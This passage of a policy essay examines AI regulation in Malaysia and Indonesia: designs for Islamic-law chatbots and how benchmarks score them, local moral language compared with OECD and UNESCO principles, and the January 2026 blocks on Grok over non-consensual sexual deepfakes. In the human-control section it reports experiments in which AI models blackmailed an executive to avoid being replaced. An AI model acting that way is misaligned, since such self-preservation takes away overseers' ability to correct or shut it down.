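Abdelaal and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time, but that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference was statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. These results are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, its chi-squared statistic would be at least 48, about three times the 16.06 reported for Claude. Either many answers were missing or one of the figures is wrong.

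Even a perfect balance among the schools of Islamic law would be a strange goal for a chatbot in Kuala Lumpur, because a Malaysian who asks how to pray without mentioning a school almost certainly wants the Shafi'i answer. Where the four schools each rule differently, a model that chose evenly among them would give that answer only a quarter of the time.

### One answer, several answers or a scholar

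One question in FiqhQA, whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, shows why the choice of design matters. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal allowed it because the Prophet prayed this way for the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik thought only the Prophet had this privilege.

A chatbot with one approved answer would tell everyone in Malaysia that the prayer is valid. According to *IslamicLegalBench*, Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot works roughly like this, drawing only on fatwas that scholars have already verified. The design is easy to test and suits the Shafi'i majority, but it would mislead a Bangladeshi worker in Penang who follows the Hanafi school, unless the chatbot said whose answer it was giving. It also gives great power to whoever approves the list, and Muslims disagree about who that should be.

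A chatbot could instead give several answers and name the school behind each. This would describe Islamic law more honestly, but it would create more chances for error. If GPT-4o's English results in FiqhQA were independent across schools, it would get all four rulings fully right only 4 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.56 × 0.41 × 0.49). Its errors surely overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 37 per cent, its lowest score, which was on the Maliki school. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time on each school would get all four right at least 80 per cent of the time. Some users would also pick whichever ruling was most convenient, which many jurists discourage.

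The third design refers the user to a human scholar, as the Fatwa Robot does when a question goes beyond its verified fatwas. This design fits Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling best, since the believer ends up following a person, but it is hard to staff. A service that received 100,000 questions a day and referred only 5 per cent of them would need 100 scholars, each answering 50 questions a day.

Benchmarks can favour one of these designs. One chatbot might answer all 100 questions in a test, getting 70 right and 30 wrong, while another refers 35 to a scholar and gets 62 right and 3 wrong. The first has the higher percentage correct, which is the headline figure in IslamicLegalBench, but the second gives a tenth as many wrong answers. IslamicLegalBench treats refusals as fairly responsible behaviour and doesn't count them as hallucinations, so a careful buyer would check the hallucination rate as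 well as the percentage correct. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question can also penalise a chatbot for saying too much, because one that correctly sets out four rulings may lose marks. Atif and colleagues admit that their scoring could penalise answers with extra but relevant detail.

For most services in Malaysia and Indonesia, a mixture of designs would work better than any single one. The chatbot could answer the funeral question with the Shafi'i ruling, name the school and add that Hanafis and Malikis disagree. But if a woman asks whether her husband's angry message has divorced her, the chatbot should refer her to a scholar or a religious court, because the answer depends on his exact words and on facts the chatbot can't check.

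## Whether local moral language changes what regulators expect of AI

Regulators in Malaysia and Indonesia mostly ask for general things, such as human control and fair treatment, and officials often explain these requests in the language of a creed, a religion or a regional culture. No official AI text in either country requires a chatbot to name the school of Islamic law behind a ruling or to send a divorce question to a religious court.

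Local moral language could change what regulators expect of AI by adding a duty that regulators elsewhere don't impose. It could also give a common duty more weight, for example if a regulator ranked respect for religion above the completeness of an AI's answer. Or it could lead officials to enforce a shared rule sooner or more harshly than other countries do. Otherwise, it only supplies a local justification for what regulators elsewhere already expect.

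One way to test whether a local moral phrase affects regulation is to remove it and see whether a company's obligations change. Another is to look for the same duty in countries that don't use the phrase. Singapore is a secular state where roughly one resident in six is Muslim, and Vietnam is a one-party communist state with very few Muslims. If both expect the same of AI as Malaysia does, the expectation probably doesn't come from Islam or the Rukun Negara.

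The comparison is imperfect because Singapore and Vietnam also appeal to local values. Singapore adopted a list of Shared Values in 1991 that includes consensus and religious harmony, and Vietnam's AI law lists compliance with Vietnamese cultural values among its principles. Two countries can also reach the same rule for different reasons, so the comparison can show that a rule doesn't need a religious reason, but it can't show that nobody had one.

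### Seven expectations compared

Indonesia's Draft AI Ethics Regulation is more specific about companies' duties than its preamble suggests. *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a note from the Jakarta law firm Makarim & Taira S., reports that the draft keeps the nine values of Circular 9 and requires companies to adopt safeguards covering at least eight matters, one of which is respect for intellectual property and culture. Pairing the two suggests the drafters were thinking of AI companies copying batik patterns or folk songs rather than chatbots offending believers. Either way, the UNESCO baseline already includes respect for culture.

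Another, less usual safeguard requires companies to consider benefit and protection for the state, as well as for people and the environment. None of the OECD's five principles is about companies protecting the state.

The table gives a verdict for each expectation, using these labels:

- **Same:** the duty matches the OECD and UNESCO baseline, and officials don't rest it on a creed or religion.
- **Reason only:** officials appeal to a creed or religion, but the duty still matches the baseline.
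- **Stricter:** the duty or its enforcement goes beyond the baseline, whatever the reason.

| Expectation | OECD and UNESCO baseline | Indonesia | Malaysia | ASEAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | People can oversee AI, override it and shut it down | Same. The draft regulation lists human control among its safeguards | Reason only. The AIGE links control to the constitution and to humans as God's vicegerents | Same. The 2024 guide sets human involvement by level of risk |
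| Answerability | A person or legal entity answers for harm | Same. Circular 9 wants someone to answer for AI information that reaches the public | Same. Gobind says people or organisations will answer under the bill | Same. Accountability is one of the guide's seven principles |
| Honesty and labelling | People know when they are dealing with AI | Stricter. Online shops must label AI content and make sure it is accurate | Same. The AIGE asks for disclosure when AI helps to make a decision | Same. The guides cover transparency and the origin of AI content |
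| Fairness | No unfair discrimination | Same. Circular 9 asks for equal access | Reason only. The AIGE pairs belief in God with avoiding religious bias | Same. AI "should not result in" unfair discrimination |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data | Same. Circular 9 refers to data protection law | Reason only. The AIGE pairs privacy with "courtesy and morality" | Same. Privacy is one of the seven principles |
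| Decency and respect for religion | Human rights and cultural diversity, but no general decency rule | Stricter. A 2020 regulation bans prohibited content, and the ministry blocked Grok under it | Stricter. The communications act covers obscene content, and the regulator blocked Grok | Same. Companies should respect "the views of different cultures", in unspecified ways |
| Shared benefit | Inclusive growth and well-being | Reason only. The 2020 strategy appeals to Pancasila but doesn't make companies share their gains | Reason only. The AIGE wants AI to benefit everyone, in line with the Rukun Negara | Same. Human-centricity covers well-being |

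Of the 21 verdicts, 13 are "same", five are "reason only" and three are "stricter". Four of the five "reason only" verdicts are Malaysian, because MOSTI went through the Rukun Negara principle by principle.

Singapore and Vietnam share most of these expectations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* summarises Singapore's principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025 that covers human control, non-discrimination and accountability. Both countries also have data protection laws. So a creed isn't needed to explain why Malaysia wants AI to be fair or to protect privacy.

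Indonesia's stricter labelling rule doesn't need a religious explanation either, since it is a consumer protection measure and Vietnam's law also requires labels on some AI-generated content. Singapore has been more cautious. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government would require filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, the digital ministry replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and pointed to its practical guidance (MDDI, 2026).

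The official texts give little sign that a creed adds weight to a shared duty. MOSTI's instruction to interpret its seven principles in line with the Rukun Negara comes closest, but it includes no example. Budiman's *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a brief for Indonesia's parliament, says more loosely that operators should ensure their AI systems don't conflict with legal norms, social values or the public interest. If a regulator enforced the part about social values, it would be a new and very broad duty, but a parliamentary researcher can't impose it.

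### Human control in October and November 2026

Gobind's warning to parliament on 28 October about AI systems that avoid shutdown relied on foreign evidence. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models working in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. But Gobind's reason for wanting stronger safeguards was national sovereignty. Astro Awani reports that in the same speech he announced plans for a sovereign AI cloud to hold strategic national information, but said data controls should be reasonable and proportionate to the risk so that Malaysia stayed open to trade.

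Concern for sovereignty could change what regulators mean by human control. Suppose a Malaysian hospital uses an AI agent that runs on a foreign company's servers. If the company's engineers can stop the agent at any time but the hospital and the Malaysian government can't, the agent is under human control, but Malaysia has little control over it. A regulator concerned with sovereignty might therefore require an off switch inside the country, or an agent that accepts a shutdown order from a Malaysian authority. Gobind hasn't proposed either, but both would follow more easily from his concern for sovereignty than from belief in God.

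President Prabowo Subianto told the ASEAN-Japan summit in Manila on 17 November that AI had made life easier and more efficient, but that it was just as important to ensure its safe use under "real and effective" human control (Putra, 2026, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*). Most of his other reported remarks were about trade, such as how online markets let a seller on a small island reach buyers in a big city. The article mentions neither Pancasila nor religion.

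Prabowo's silence about Pancasila is only weak evidence, since a summit with Japan is an unlikely place to explain Indonesia's national principles. Gobind's silence about the Rukun Negara is stronger evidence, because he was speaking to Malaysian legislators.

Whether regulators require human control for safety or religious reasons may matter more later. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency patients makes two serious mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. When nurses can override it, the number rises to five because they often overrule it when it is right. If human control is valuable only because it makes AI safer, the hospital should remove the override. If people must keep authority because God made them responsible for the world, as MOSTI's page on Islam suggests, the hospital should probably keep the override and train the nurses better. Regulators haven't had to choose between these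 reasons yet because they still expect human control to reduce mistakes.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available as an app and through the social network X. In early January 2026, people were using its image tool to edit photos of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia*, cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts at such edits in ten minutes on 2 January. Three Southeast Asian governments then blocked Grok.

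| Country | What the government did | Legal ground | Basis for restoring access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January; announced its return on 1 February | Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation on private electronic systems | X's written commitment to improve the service and prevent misuse, with further checks |
| Malaysia | Sent notices on 3 and 8 January; blocked Grok on 11 January; restored it on 23 January | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | X's confirmation that it had added safeguards, with continued monitoring |
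| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January; announced its return on 21 January | Several laws, including the Anti-Child Pornography Act 2009 | A commitment to remove the image-manipulation tools, with continued monitoring |
| Singapore | Held talks with X; no block | Code of Practice for Online Safety | Not applicable |

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said she was protecting women, children and the wider public from fake pornography. She called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens", in DW's translation. Alexander Sabar, a senior official in her ministry, cited privacy and people's rights over their own image, according to Fortune (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) gives the same grounds of rights, dignity and security. The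 order's legal basis was a rule that operators must not carry or spread prohibited content, and it did not include Circular 9, the ministry's own code of AI ethics.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) used more language about decency. Fortune (2026) reported that it objected to obscene, indecent and grossly offensive images as well as non-consensual ones. But its main complaint was technical. In The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the commission explains that X had relied mostly on users to report bad images and had not dealt with risks in the tool's design and operation. It called the block a "preventive and proportionate measure".

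The commission wanted Grok to stop making the images, not just delete them after a complaint, which is close to enforcing an alignment target. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) confirms that the commission had already demanded technical controls in its earlier notices. The MCMC restored access based on "initial assurances" from X, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026), and did not describe the new safeguards in detail. VOI's *Komdigi Opens Again Access to Elon Musk's Grok After Being Blocked* reports that Indonesia's ministry planned to keep verifying the measures X had taken.

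The Indonesian block was also incomplete. On the morning of 12 January, Ashri's newspaper, Kompas, could still get answers from Grok, although only paying subscribers could freely make and edit images, a limit X itself had introduced on 9 January.

### The same images in other countries

The Philippines is the most useful comparison, because it is mostly Catholic and has neither Pancasila nor the Rukun Negara. Its officials cited the misuse of Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images, the risk to women and minors, and breaches of Philippine law, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*. Newswav's *Grok ban to be lifted once 'protections are in place'* also quotes the responsible minister, Henry Aguda, as saying that technology should "uphold human dignity". His government got the most specific public promise of the three. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access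 to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that Grok's developer agreed to remove its image-manipulation tools.

Other governments objected to the same images without blocking the chatbot. French authorities said they would investigate, India wrote to X, and some American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. A British minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that nobody should have to endure such images, according to Parallel Parliament's *X Corp* (2026). Singapore's media regulator told The Straits Times that it was in talks with X, which had stopped Grok from producing intimate images without consent. According to MDDI (2026), Singapore's police had received no reports about such images from Grok by the end of January.

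The objection itself is hard to attribute to Islam or a national creed, since secular and Christian politicians made it too. Governments differed in how fast and how severely they acted. Indonesia blocked Grok three days after announcing an investigation, and Malaysia did so eight days after its first notice. The Singapore international studies school RSIS (2026) argued that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had moved from slow adopters to early movers in AI oversight.

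Legal powers probably explain much of the difference in speed. Indonesia's ministry can order internet providers to block a service without first going to court. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom normally has to investigate and then ask a court to restrict access, so British officials would have needed more time even if they had been equally shocked.

Sexual images of fictional or consenting adults would be a better test of religious influence, because a rule about decency would forbid them while a rule about consent would not. Officials in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur emphasised real victims, so their statements don't show which rule they would have applied to images without victims. X's private promises might show this, but neither government published them in full.

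### Templates, investment and sovereignty

Most of the wording of the AI guidelines is borrowed. This includes Indonesia's Circular 9, since nearly all of its values match the baseline, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as focused on the national context. ASEAN took the nine areas in its expanded guide on generative AI from Singapore's framework of May 2024.

Indonesian politicians openly compare their country with others. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a parliamentary commission proposed adding an AI bill to the 2027 legislative programme so that Indonesia could catch up with its neighbours. ANTARA reports that Indonesia has also called for international standards for trustworthy AI. A government that wanted a distinctly Indonesian rule would have less reason to call for international standards,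 although it might hope to influence them.

Investment explains the leniency of the rules better than it explains their content. Fitrianggraeni and Putri list investor confidence among the aims of Indonesia's draft regulation. Officials may fear that penalties would drive companies away, but an article in the press collection of Perpustakaan DPR RI, the parliament's library, argues that enforcement is unlikely to make large technology companies leave Indonesia, since they pay heavy fines in Europe and continue to operate there. The Grok case supports this argument, since X negotiated with all three governments that blocked the chatbot.

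Concern for sovereignty explains some of the newer ideas, including protection of the state in Indonesia's draft. At a meeting in Jakarta in June 2026, the information technology adviser Ilham Habibie and the American professor Craig Warren Smith launched a declaration on "Middle Way AI". *Inisiasi Jakarta Middle Way AI di Perkenalkan* (2026) describes the middle way as a path between domination by global markets and regulation so strict that it stops innovation, although the name recalls a Buddhist teaching and Islam has a similar ideal of moderation, *wasatiyyah*. The declaration emphasises control over national data and wider access to technology. Representatives of several government bodies attended the meeting, but the declaration isn't a regulation.

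Prabowo made a similar point about access at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November. *Singgung AI di KTT APEC, Prabowo* (Mufarida, 2026) reports his warning that innovation must not divide rich and poor. *Prabowo urges developing countries to play role in AI development* (Antara News, 2026) reports that he wanted developing countries to take part in developing AI. The warning fits Pancasila's principle of social justice, but it also fits the interests of any large developing country, and it imposes no duty on companies.

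### Existing content law

Existing content law best explains the blocking of Grok. Both countries already had strict rules against online pornography, and Fortune reports that Indonesia has charged local and foreign creators on the subscription site OnlyFans under its 2008 pornography law. None of the explanations above accounts for the blocking, since the OECD doesn't tell governments to block chatbots and a ministry worried about investors would have preferred to wait.

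The Indonesian ministry didn't need a religious reason to block Grok, because it had already used the 2020 regulation against companies for reasons unrelated to morality. In 2022 it blocked several platforms, including PayPal and the games store Steam, because they had not registered with the government. The International Commission of Jurists (2023), a human rights organisation, asked a Jakarta court to review those blocks in light of Indonesia's duties on free expression and privacy.

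However, content law is also where religious language has had the most effect. Article 2 of Indonesia's 2008 pornography law lists the principles behind it, starting with belief in one God. The law defines pornography partly by whether material violates society's norms of decency, so an image can be illegal even if it has no victim. Islamic parties supported the law, while many people in mostly Hindu Bali opposed it, partly because they feared for traditional dance and art. An image generator that follows this law has to refuse some requests that it could accept in Britain.

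Even so, Singapore and Vietnam also ban the distribution of pornography. Religion may explain why Indonesian legislators passed their law, but it can't be the only reason a country would want an AI system to refuse requests for pornography. The same is true of insults to religion, which are an offence in Singapore and prohibited by Vietnam's religion law.

Protection of official doctrine is more distinctive. A 1965 Indonesian decree banned people from publicly promoting interpretations that deviate from the core teachings of a recognised religion, and Malaysian states can declare teachings deviant by fatwa. Singapore's religious harmony law targets hatred and insult, not unorthodox belief. If Indonesian regulators applied the decree's standard to chatbots, they might have to stop explaining Ahmadi beliefs sympathetically. That would be a new duty with a religious source, but the Indonesian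 government does not appear to have imposed it on an AI company.

### Speech and minorities

The strongest objection to moral language in AI rules is that officials can use it to silence people who have harmed nobody. Ashri reports that Musk called the blocking of Grok an attempt to censor free speech. The charge is weak for sexual images of real people, who have a much stronger claim than the users who want to make such images. It is more reasonable for the rest of the chatbot, because Indonesia's order covered the Grok application, which people also use to write letters and look things up. Meutya did not explain which of Grok's services she was blocking or for how long.

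Indonesia's 2020 regulation gives officials wide discretion because it prohibits content that causes public unrest or disturbs public order, as well as content that breaks the law. *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021), by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, criticises the regulation's overbroad scope and excessive penalties. A chatbot's summary of reports of killings by soldiers in Papua, for example, could be accurate and still cause unrest.

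Indonesian journalists petitioned the country's Constitutional Court to limit the government's power to block content. The court's *Summary of the Decision of Case Number 81/PUU-XVIII/2020* names the petitioners as Arnoldus Belau and the Alliance of Independent Journalists. Belau edits a Papuan news site that the government blocked in 2016. The court rejected the petition in 2021.

Appeals to culture have already changed how technology companies treat gay people in Indonesia. In 2016 the messaging company LINE removed stickers with gay themes from its Indonesian shop after public complaints and government pressure. A ministry spokesman said that social media companies had to respect the culture and local wisdom of countries where they had many users. In 2018 Google removed the gay dating app Blued from its Indonesian store at the government's request. In its 2024 guide, ASEAN uses very similar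 words to ask AI companies to respect local norms. An official could cite that wording to ask that a chatbot refuse to tell a gay teenager where to find support.

This history suggests that moral language can have practical effects, even though the AI guidelines add almost no duties of this kind. A company that has removed stickers to satisfy a ministry may also restrict its chatbot's content without waiting for a rule, leaving no official order to challenge.

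Decency rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Baiq Nuril, a school employee on the island of Lombok, recorded a phone call in which her head teacher talked to her about sex. In 2018 Indonesia's Supreme Court sentenced her to six months in prison because the indecent recording had spread. She avoided prison only because President Joko Widodo granted her an amnesty. Under a rule based on consent, she would have been treated as the victim. In Malaysia, prosecutors used section 233 in 2021 against the activist Heidy Quah over a Facebook post about the treatment of refugees in immigration detention.

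Many women would probably see the government's block on Grok as protection rather than censorship. Ashri describes a student in Central Java who made pornographic deepfakes of other students, some of whom then stayed away from campus for a time. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads an Indonesian group against misinformation, supported the block and wanted the government to extend it to other apps that undress people in photos.

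### Whose values does an AI system follow without local rules?

Defenders of local standards can reply that every alignment target reflects someone's values. Kompas ran a small test of this in January 2026, asking three chatbots for an edited picture of someone in a bikini. ChatGPT's response cited the sexualised clothing and the risk if the person's age was uncertain, while Gemini complied. Grok's editing tools were mainly limited to paying customers. None of the three companies was neutral, and Indonesians had not voted on any of their policies.

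Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads the undergraduate AI programme at Universitas Indonesia, thought Grok's behaviour reflected X's loose rules on content, including pornography. Adila considered the misuse contrary to Indonesian culture and ethics, supported the block, and wanted the government to press for technical changes to prevent the images. On this view, the government was replacing a foreign company's values with ones that more Indonesians share.

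The reply succeeds against the view that AI systems would be neutral if governments left them alone, but it doesn't show that a government may impose whatever values it likes. People who dislike ChatGPT's policy can switch to Gemini, but they have no lawful way around a national block. Ahmadis and gay Indonesians are also local people with their own values, so appealing to "local values" can't settle their disputes with the majority.

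A regulator can avoid much of this problem by naming the harm. "Do not make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent" is a clear alignment target. Developers can test for it, victims can show that a company has broken it, and Muslims and atheists can both support it. "Respect the nation's values" gives developers little to test, and their safest way to comply is to refuse anything an official might object to.

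People also need a way to object when a company or regulator goes too far. Ramzy M. and others have proposed human review when an AI system removes a post or suspends or closes an account, with written reasons sent to the user within 14 days. This would help less when a chatbot refuses to answer a teenager's question, because the proposal doesn't cover refusals.
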